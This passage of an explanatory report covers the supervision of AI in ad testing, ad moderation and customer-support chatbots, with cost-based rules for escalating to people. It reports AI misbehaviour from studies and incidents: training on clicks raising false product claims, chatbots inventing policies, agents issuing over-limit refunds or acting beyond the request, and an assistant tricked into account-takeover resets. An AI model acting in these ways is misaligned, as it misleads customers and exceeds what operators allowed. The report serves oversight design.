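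A false winner loses the shop no clicks, since it is as good as the ad it replaces, but the shop may draw the wrong lesson from it. If the injury headline wins by luck, the shop may conclude that health claims sell shoes and ask the model for more of them.

The shop also needs a stopping rule, usually a number of views fixed in advance. If it checks the results ten times and stops as soon as a difference seems significant, its chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 19%. Many platforms shift traffic towards the leading ads as results come in, which wastes fewer views on poor ones. But a good ad that starts badly may never get enough views to recover, and a misleading ad that draws clicks reaches more people before anyone has reviewed it. An advertiser with little time should therefore review the ads with the most views first.

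A guardrail metric is meant to catch an ad that performs well for the wrong reasons. The shop might drop any headline that increases refunds, however many clicks it attracts. But refunds are rare. Suppose 3% of viewers click, 2% of those buy shoes, and 4% of buyers ask for a refund. Then 100,000 views produce 3,000 clicks, 60 sales and two or three refunds. If a false claim doubled the refund rate, the shop would see about five refunds, which could easily be chance, whereas someone who reads the headline can spot the false claim in seconds. Staged release, in which the shop shows new headlines to a small share of customers at first, would make refunds even scarcer.

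### Training a model on clicks

A company can also use the results of past tests to train the model that writes the ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their text and noted which version had the higher click rate. They used these pairs to train a scoring model, then trained a language model to write text that would score well. Penalties kept the text from growing too long or moving too far from the original model's style.

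In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the new model or to one trained to imitate selected ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the new model, at about 3.3% rather than 3.1%. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is reasonable evidence of an improvement but leaves its size very uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

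Advertisers had to approve all generated text before it ran. They could select up to five versions of each ad, edit them, or ignore the suggestions. The result applies to a tool with a person checking every line, a much safer arrangement than the automatic changes that surprised REI and Snag. The researchers rewarded the model only for clicks, because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, and they didn't measure whether the claims in the ads were true.

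El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this kind of training makes models less honest. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and told them to write sales pitches that stayed truthful. GPT-4o-mini, playing customers with different invented personalities, chose between pairs of pitches. The researchers then trained the models on the winning pitches and looked for false claims in what they wrote about new products. In one example, the original model wrote about a watch case without mentioning its material. After training, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned silicone.

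El and Zou's main result for sales is a 6.3% gain alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that increased deception by 14.0%, the trained Llama model won 55.9% of its contests against the original, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. False claims rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and the whole increase came from one round. In the other two, the rate of false claims was identical before and after training.

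That single result is therefore weak, but the wider pattern is stronger evidence. El and Zou tried both models with two training methods and two kinds of simulated customers, and false claims increased in all eight combinations. The largest relative increase, 57%, came with almost no gain in sales, so false claims didn't rise only where they helped sales. Training models on winning ads seems to encourage confident detail, whether or not it is true or helps to sell the product.

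The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it or leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers might punish invented claims. They also tested the trained Llama model's text on people, who preferred it to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the text more persuasive to humans too. But these people couldn't inspect the watch case either.

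### How platforms review ads

The platform's review could catch some of what advertisers miss. Google's problem in the early 2020s was that large language models were good at judging ads but too expensive to run on all of them. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe a solution that took advantage of how repetitive ads are:

1. Software picked out images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a history of them.
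2. It removed duplicates and chose a varied set of representatives from the rest.
3. A language model judged each representative against a policy.
4. The software gave the same label to near-identical images, and used all the labelled images to find candidates for the next round.

The model needed to examine only about 400,000 of the 400 million image ads collected over 30 days. Copying its labels to similar images doubled the number of violations found. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as Google's older model, with better precision, and helped cut views of violating image ads by over 15%. These results cover only the policy on nudity and other sexual content.

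Grouping also multiplies mistakes, since one wrong judgement spreads to every similar image. It works much better for nudity, where near-identical pictures nearly always deserve the same label, than for claims, where "up to 5% off" and "up to 50% off" can look almost the same on an otherwise identical banner. The search for candidates can also miss a new kind of violation from an account with a clean record, because the violation may resemble nothing the system has processed before.

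Luo and colleagues at Google soon developed another approach, using a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form. Software can then compare an image directly with a written description of a violation, so reviewers can start looking for a new kind of bad ad without first collecting examples.

By the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most responsive search ads instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. This review happens before Google chooses which of the advertiser's separate lines will appear together. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year, over 99% of them before anyone saw them, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Like TikTok's proactive rate, the 99% leaves out the bad ads that were never caught. Google also says it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers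 by 80%, but doesn't say how many there had been.

Researchers at Meta are working on the harder problem of misleading ads. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes separate summaries of an ad and the web page it leads to. A second model reads only these summaries and the policy, then decides whether the page contradicts the ad or fails to deliver what it promises. A person can read the summaries to see what the second model based its decision on. But if a summary leaves out a crucial detail, the second model can't recover it.

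The researchers tested the system on about 2,000 ads labelled by specialists. Its score for recognising honest ads, which combines precision and recall, was 23.6% higher than that of a large model working from the policy alone. They chose this as their main measure because mistakes would block legitimate ads. Another version, whose examples of misleading ads were all invented, detected violations almost as well as the version with full data. That could let a platform enforce a new rule before it has collected any real violations.

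The method compares an ad with the advertiser's own website. If the shoe shop's website also says that the shoes prevent injuries, the system is unlikely to flag the claim. It would be more likely to flag the £39 price for the waterproof boots, because the website would show a different price.

### Meta's threshold for suspected scammers

A platform also has to decide how sure it must be before it bans an advertiser. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud (article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but had to pay more to win the auctions that decide which ads appear. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids".

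Suppose the system's estimates are accurate and it gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent. They fall below the 95% threshold for a ban, so all 1,000 stay, though about 800 are scammers. Banning them would also shut out about 200 honest businesses. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 scammers alone. But Meta also had penalty bids as a middle option, which could reduce the number of scam ads people saw but also earned Meta more from each one that still ran.

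Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the surcharges didn't offset the revenue Meta lost. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

The documents also describe a guardrail metric, but it protected Meta's revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake counted towards the limit too. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

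Meta had estimated internally that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it.

A lower threshold would still have missed some scams, because they didn't break Meta's rules as written. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand. A Meta presentation said they broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

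## How are customer-support chatbots supervised?

Companies supervise support chatbots by choosing the documents the chatbots draw on, limiting what they can do to a customer's account, setting rules for when staff take over, and grading conversations afterwards. Unlike an ad, a support chatbot can act on what it tells a customer, for example by sending a refund. Because customers write in their own words, the company can't approve a fixed set of replies in advance, as an advertiser can with headlines.

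### One refund request

The clothing shop's customer asks the chatbot to refund the coat she bought in a sale three weeks ago. The chatbot's language model wasn't trained on the shop's rules, so software first searches the shop's documents for passages about returns and gives them to the model along with her question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's support system, which picks 75 candidates from about ten thousand documents and uses a second model to narrow them to the best eight.

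If the search finds the general returns policy but misses the page on sale items, the model will probably offer the customer thirty days to return a sale item. The reply will look well supported because it matches a real document. The shop can reduce this risk by deleting old versions of its policies and putting each exception on the same page as the rule.

The model also needs facts about this customer, so it calls a tool, a small program that looks up her order and returns the date and price. Other tools send refunds, cancel orders or update addresses. The shop decides which tools the model can call, and can build limits into the tools. If the refund tool rejects sale items after fourteen days, the chatbot can't refund the coat, however persuasive the customer is. A limit that appears only in the model's written instructions works only if the model applies it correctly every time.

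The chatbot then replies and either closes the case or hands it to an employee. Typically, it hands over a case because the customer asks for a person, the subject is on a list the company has drawn up, or the chatbot can't find an answer. The employee needs a summary that includes anything the chatbot has already promised.

A chatbot can fail to hand a customer over to a person when it should. Sierra, which sells support chatbots, also runs a public test of them. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), when simulated customers grew frustrated, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models stuck to their original plan.

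### Closed conversations and solved problems

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without an employee stepping in, and the resolution rate is the share of customers whose problem was solved. A contained conversation may have ended because the customer got her refund, gave up, or believed a wrong answer. A customer who believed a wrong answer might still give the chatbot five stars.

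A company can raise containment while solving fewer of its customers' problems. In this invented example, 1,000 customers contact a company before it hides the button for reaching a person, and another 1,000 contact it afterwards.

| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ends the conversation alone | 700 | 850 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 560 | 590 |
| Employee takes over | 300 | 150 |
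| Problems employees solve | 270 | 135 |
| All problems solved | 830 | 725 |

Containment rises from 70% to 85% and employees have half as many cases, but 105 more customers leave with their problem unsolved. A manager who watches only the first two numbers will see an improvement. The same thing can happen without anyone hiding a button, because developers who choose between versions of a chatbot by containment will favour one that talks customers out of asking for a person.

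Resolution is harder to measure. Companies can ask customers whether the chatbot solved their problem, but many don't answer, and the coat customer would have said yes. They can count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't come back within a week, but people who give up don't come back either. For refunds and other actions, they can check the account to see whether the right thing happened. For advice, the shop could contact a random sample of customers a few weeks later and ask how things turned out.

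Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published one of the best-known sets of support figures. In February 2024 it said its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). By Klarna's own figures, repeat inquiries had also fallen by 25%, and the average conversation took two minutes rather than 11. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence than containment would be, though some of those customers may have given up. Conversations may be shorter partly because the chatbot was getting the easier questions.

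In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

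Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna employed through outside firms. Klarna also kept using the chatbot, and that autumn he said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Those figures don't show whether quality recovered.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission,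 Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed its decision within weeks of announcing it.

In August the bank apologised and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The queue for staff can still grow while a voice bot takes 2,000 calls a week, because more customers are calling or because callers ring back after the bot fails to help them. The bank needed to know how many calls were still reaching its employees before deciding how many jobs to cut.

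### Scoring conversations

Call centres have long checked quality by having an analyst read or listen to a few per cent of conversations. The analyst fills in a scorecard on whether the employee confirmed the customer's identity, gave the right answer, recorded the case and was polite. This works reasonably well for people, because a handful of conversations can reveal an employee's habits, and a manager can then coach them.

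Random sampling works less well for a chatbot, whose mistakes tend to cluster around particular subjects. Suppose a clothing shop's chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, 100 of them about returning sale items. An analyst would need more than 80 hours to read a 2% sample of 1,000 conversations at five minutes each, and only about two of those conversations would involve returning sale items.

Many companies now use an AI grader, a model that labels or scores another system's outputs, to score every conversation on a similar scorecard. The shop could then compare the scores of all 100 conversations about sale items from before and after it corrected the policy page. It could also find every other customer who was told they had thirty days and write to them before they tried to return anything. Graders make mistakes too, so people still have to check a sample of the scores.

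To compare versions of its support model, Airbnb scored replies for helpfulness in two ways and combined the results. One score came from a model that Airbnb had trained on human preferences. The other was the number of times GPT-4 judged the reply helpful when asked with seven different prompts. Each method agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time.

Scoring every conversation doesn't help with problems that leave no trace in the text. Neither an analyst nor a model can tell from a transcript alone that a refund never arrived, or that the person asking for access to an account doesn't own it. If the grader uses the same outdated returns policy as the chatbot, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. The grader needs the account records, and someone has to make sure its copy of the policy is current.

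### Learning from support staff

Employees who answer customers know things that aren't in the company's documents. Zhao and colleagues tested a way to collect that knowledge at Airbnb. The system showed 40 support employees in the United States two suggested replies to a customer's message. The employees recorded which reply they preferred, whether they used it and why, which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. Airbnb used these notes, from more than 5,000 cases, to retrain the models that find documents and write replies.

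Airbnb used to collect these labels separately, in spreadsheets and other labelling software, and retraining took three months. It now takes weeks. The share of relevant documents that the search found rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and the score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Employees preferred the new model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and the rate at which they used the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

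The new method accounts for only part of the improvement. Retraining on the older kind of labels produced about half of the improvement in both search and correctness. The test cases also came from the new annotation process, so they may have favoured models trained on the same kind of notes.

In a second experiment with about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with employees' notes on missing information 76.5% of the time when employees wrote them during the conversation, but only 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. For the other kinds of notes, agreement was almost the same either way. A company with a busy live chat could therefore ask employees to note gaps in the documents immediately and write the other notes later.

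Airbnb's employees decided what to send to each customer, so the study doesn't show how well a chatbot would do alone. It was also short and covered only English. But it suggests that a company loses useful corrections as it automates more conversations, because no employee is checking and sending the chatbot's replies. The nearest substitute is the handoff. When an employee solves a case that the chatbot couldn't, the company can add what the employee knew to the documents.

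### Succeeding more than once

A chatbot may receive the same request thousands of times, so a supervisor needs to know whether it will handle that request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at Sierra, tests for this. A language model plays a customer with a task, such as returning a water bottle and asking how much money that would save. The chatbot has a policy to follow and tools for changing a shop's or airline's database. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the chatbot gave the customer the information the task required.

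The test is quick and consistent because nobody has to judge the conversation. But a chatbot can pass even if it breaks a rule, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the probability that a chatbot succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. They estimate it for each task by running the task *n* times and calculating the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. A chatbot that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 21%, because only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain no failures.

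In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task eight times in a row, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 61% if the model had always passed the same tasks and failed the rest, and about 2% if every attempt at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success. The model could evidently do some tasks reliably, but its success on many others depended partly on chance. A company that tested each kind of request only once before release could have approved the chatbot to handle many that it would later fail.

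Sierra now says that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in the older retail, airline and telecom tests on one attempt. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a university leaderboard, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of faults such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. The best system scored 83.1% on the remaining 26.

The leaderboard also tests whether a system's low confidence is a useful warning of failure. For the best system, there is a 68% chance that it was more confident about a randomly chosen task it passed than about one it failed, compared with 50% if confidence were uninformative. Across the 13 systems listed, the figure ranged from 42% to 75%. With so few tasks these numbers are rough, but they suggest that a chatbot's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to hand a customer over to a person. *Towards a Science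 of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which introduced these measures, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

A newer test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the work of a large company. It uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents, and 97 tasks that each need information from about 19 documents on average. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and none passed more than 13.4% four times in a row. Poor searching explained only part of the failures, since the best model still passed only 39.7% when the researchers supplied exactly the documents needed.

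Scores have since doubled. Sierra reported that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% and passed 20.6% of the tasks four times in a row. By December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be exactly comparable with Sierra's.

Some of the failures would look like good service in a transcript. In one task, the customer falsely claimed that the bank had approved all her disputed charges, and many models credited her account without checking. Errors of this kind made up about 4% of failures. Other failures came from wrong assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models considered only credit cards. Sierra also found models that did more than the customer asked, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement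 card.

These scores don't predict how many real customers a chatbot would help. The tasks are deliberately difficult, while many real questions are simple. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't reproduce the local expressions, poor grammar and vague requests of real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests like these. A company can use the tests to rule out a weak model, but it still needs to sample its own conversations.

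### What oversight missed at Air Canada, Cursor and Meta

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to an airline web page that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

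Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on its answer. It didn't rule that the chatbot had changed the airline's policy. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

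Air Canada could have caught the error before any customer saw it just by having an employee ask the chatbot about each fare policy and compare the answers with the correct policies on its website. Relying on complaints took much longer. Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November, but an employee didn't admit until 8 February that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and say that the airline would update it. Air Canada still fought the claim after that admission.

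In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them asked why, a support chatbot that signed its emails "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, later wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the problem.

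The chatbot answered a report of a possible bug with an invented policy. Because the question then seemed answered, nothing prompted a handover to an engineer. Meanwhile, customers shared the reply online, and some said they were cancelling. Cursor could have required the chatbot to cite a current document whenever it stated a policy, and to hand the case over if it couldn't find one. That rule wouldn't have helped the coat customer, because the chatbot she used could have cited a real policy that didn't apply to her coat.

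Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram could start a password reset for people who were locked out of their accounts. The software didn't properly check that the person asking was entitled to the account, and attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April 2026 and affected 20,225 people, and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. According to SecurityWeek, attackers reached the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora, among others.

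The true number may be lower, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the count as an upper limit for this reason. Meta also said that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. But Meta had let the assistant start resets without making sure that the identity check behind them worked. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), said that chatbots, like human support staff, can be tricked into giving access to the wrong person. A company therefore needs an identity check that works even when the chatbot has been tricked.

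Reading conversations might not have exposed the attacks, because a successful takeover could look like a locked-out user getting back into an account, which a measure of containment would count as a success. The evidence was in the reset records and in complaints from owners who had lost their accounts, but the breach lasted more than six weeks. Meta found it the day instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram. It switched off the assistant that day and cancelled the reset links that attackers might still use. Owners who had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept control of their accounts.

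## Which outputs should be held for a person?

A supervisor can hold an output because of what it would do or because it is likely to be wrong. A large refund may have to wait for an employee even when the chatbot rates the customer as almost certain to deserve it. Supervisors may also hold an ordinary reply if there are signs that the chatbot misinterpreted the question. Most companies need both kinds of hold, because estimates of error are least reliable where mistakes do the most harm.

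### Holding by kind

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to assign a low, medium or high risk rating to each tool a chatbot can use. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether anyone can reverse the change, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is involved. If the rating is high, the system can run extra checks or pass the case to a person. The guide's examples of actions that need a person are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. The same reasoning works for moderation and advertising.

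| Output | Effect of a mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a user's account | The owner may lose years of photos and messages for good | A person decides |
| A $1,200 refund | The shop is unlikely to get the money back | Software blocks it until a manager approves |
| A health claim in an ad | Buyers rely on it, and the advertiser may have broken the law | The ad waits until someone has seen the evidence |
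| A reply about a delivery date | The customer asks again | The chatbot answers at once |

These decisions don't depend on the model's confidence. A company can sometimes make an action safe enough to automate by making it reversible. If a platform hides an account for 30 days before deleting it, the owner can object while it can still be restored.

Holding outputs by kind works best for actions. A chatbot can send a refund only by calling the refund tool, so software can detect every attempt and read the exact amount. Claims in text are harder to hold because a word list or a model has to identify them first and may miss some.

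### Checks in ordinary software

Some rules don't need a person, because a few lines of code can apply them. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an operator asked an AI agent for an immediate $1,200 refund. The amount was over the limit, so the agent should have escalated the request and paid nothing. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials and escalated correctly in only three.

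A payment limit in the tool would have stopped the $1,200 payment, but the agent could still have sent $500, which the customer had never agreed to accept. Preventing that takes another rule, such as requiring a record of the customer's consent.

Code can also check facts about an order. One test shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule when a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account, despite having the rule in their instructions. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), software compared a proposed $989.70 refund with the order's payment history and blocked it from going to the customer's Mastercard. The agent explained the policy, the customer accepted a gift card, and the refund went through without an employee's involvement.

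Such checks add almost no delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. But the code can be wrong too, especially when a language model writes it from a policy document. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), such code at first wrongly flagged 11.3% of the correct changes an airline's chatbot tried to make. The researchers then showed the model examples of the calls its code had flagged and let it repair the code once, which cut the false alarms to 1.4%.

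### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

For everything else, the supervisor needs to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. Suppose an output has probability *p* of being wrong, a mistake costs *C*, and a review costs *r*. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If a person reviews the output and always gets it right, the cost is *r*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *r*, or when *p* is greater than *r*/*C*. If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $20, the cut-off is 0.50/20, or 2.5%.

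At that cut-off, 39 of every 40 outputs would have been fine without a review. When nearly every case is fine, reviewers may trust the system too much (automation bias) and miss mistakes, which weakens the case for escalating. If they catch only 80% of mistakes, the cut-off rises to about 3.1%.

The cut-off also changes with the cost of the mistake. It is 25% for a delivery reply that would cost $2 to put right, and 0.04%, or about one in 2,400, for a $1,200 refund. No chatbot can estimate its own errors precisely enough to distinguish a risk of one in 2,400 from one in 500, so a company should hold all large refunds, whatever risk the chatbot estimates for each.

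OpenAI recommends human oversight of such actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". That could take a long time, because even if reviewers approved 1,000 large refunds in a row without finding a mistake, the true error rate could still be around 0.3%. At $1,200 a mistake, the expected cost would be $3.60 per refund, seven times the cost of a review.

In moderation, a post the system is fairly sure about can need review more than one it is unsure about, because wrongly leaving a post up and wrongly removing it may do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a photo has a 50% chance of being bullying, and either mistake would do 2 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit whether the system leaves the photo up or removes it. Another post has only a 5% chance of being a real threat, but leaving up a real threat would do 100 units of harm, while removing a joke would do 2.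 Leaving this post up has an expected harm of 5 units and removing it has an expected harm of 1.9, so the system's better choice is to remove it. A review of the possible threat is therefore worth nearly twice as much as a review of the photo.

A platform that reviews only posts with middling scores would choose the photo. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise the common practice of using fixed thresholds, partly for this reason and partly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers keep changing.

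### When reviewers run out of hours

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always free. When more cases are above the cut-off than reviewers can handle, the supervisor has to rank them by how much each review is expected to save. If some reviews take longer than others, the supervisor should rank cases by expected saving per minute of review.

Suppose a support chatbot handles 10,000 cases a day, and its estimates of error are accurate. Five reviewers spend two minutes on each case, so together they can review 1,200 in an eight-hour day.

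| Chance of error | Cases on a normal day | Expected mistakes | Cases when volume doubles | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 600 | 60 |
| 4% | 800 | 32 | 1,600 | 64 |
| 0.5% | 8,800 | 44 | 17,600 | 88 |

On a normal day the reviewers can handle all 1,200 cases above the 2.5% cut-off but no more, and 44 mistakes reach customers. When volume doubles, 2,400 cases are above the cut-off. If the company changes nothing, the backlog grows by 1,200 cases a day, and after five days a new case waits five days for review.

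If the reviewers take the riskiest cases first, they can review every case with at least a 10% chance of error and 400 of those with a 4% chance. The other 1,200 go out unreviewed, with 48 mistakes among them. In total, 136 mistakes reach customers, three times as many as before the volume doubled.

Even on a normal day, reviewers have too little spare time, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, if a single reviewer averages two minutes a case and is busy 80% of the time, cases wait about eight minutes on average. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 38 minutes.

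Waiting also has a cost, which the supervisor can add to the cost of the review. If a case would wait four hours and each hour costs the shop $0.25 in goodwill, escalating it costs $1.50 rather than $0.50, and the cut-off rises from 2.5% to 7.5%. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out the best rule of this kind, which also counts the delay that each new case causes for later ones. Their rule escalates fewer cases as the queue grows. In their simulations, it generally did much better than rules that ignored the queue whenever reviewers were congested.

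Lykouris and Weng propose a similar moderation rule that compares the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. They cite 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is roughly 130,000 posts per reviewer per day, so even a tiny increase in the share of posts the system escalates can overwhelm the staff.

### Why a model's stated confidence misleads

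All these calculations need a probability of error. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is, but the answer is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence.

Language models tend to be overconfident. Researchers have found this across models, subjects and ways of asking, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). The confidence that small models report can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

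A model writes its confidence score as text, and the process that produces the score may have little to do with whether the answer is true. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models. These components responded to the answer the model had settled on, largely regardless of whether it was correct. *Position* (2026) notes that calibration sometimes gets worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

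Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Saketos and colleagues did this 20 times per question with two small Qwen models. Agreement was a fairly good guide to accuracy on school mathematics. On medical exam questions, however, answers that came up 20 times out of 20 were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A supervisor who trusted the agreement would review none of these unanimous answers, and if a wrong answer cost $20, the larger model's would cost an average of $4.20 each.

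A supervisor can correct for overconfidence by checking past cases. If people examine several hundred replies to which the chatbot gave 99% confidence and find that 6% were wrong, the system can treat 99% as meaning 94%. Someone has to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of questions changes. And if the chatbot gives nearly every reply 99%, the corrected figure is accurate on average but doesn't help reviewers decide which replies to read.

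### Training a model to predict mistakes

A company can instead train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for moderation. They asked language models whether a post broke a rule and allowed four answers: yes, no, not enough evidence, or policy unclear. Their predictor combined three kinds of clues:

- the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, including how far the top answer led the next
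- the confidence the model stated
- whether the model had answered that the evidence or the policy was inadequate.

The predictor is a weighted sum of these clues, with weights learned from posts whose correct answers were known. The last clue can also be used to send the case to the right person. Senior reviewers can take posts with missing evidence, such as the photo of the sleeping colleague, and unclear policies go back to the people who write them.

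Bachar and colleagues tested the predictor on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared it with never escalating and with three simple rules that used only the answer probabilities. Asking the models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made calibration worse. The best result came from GPT-4o-mini on the texts, where the predictor escalated 148 of roughly 900 decisions at a reported cost of $38, while the best simple rule escalated 331 at a reported cost of $132.

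The $38 understates the cost. The test included 150 mistakes, and never escalating cost $127, so each mistake cost about 85 cents. Bachar and colleagues priced a review at about 64% of a mistake, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Their formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice, because it leaves the mistake out of the cost of uncaught errors and then subtracts the mistake's cost again.

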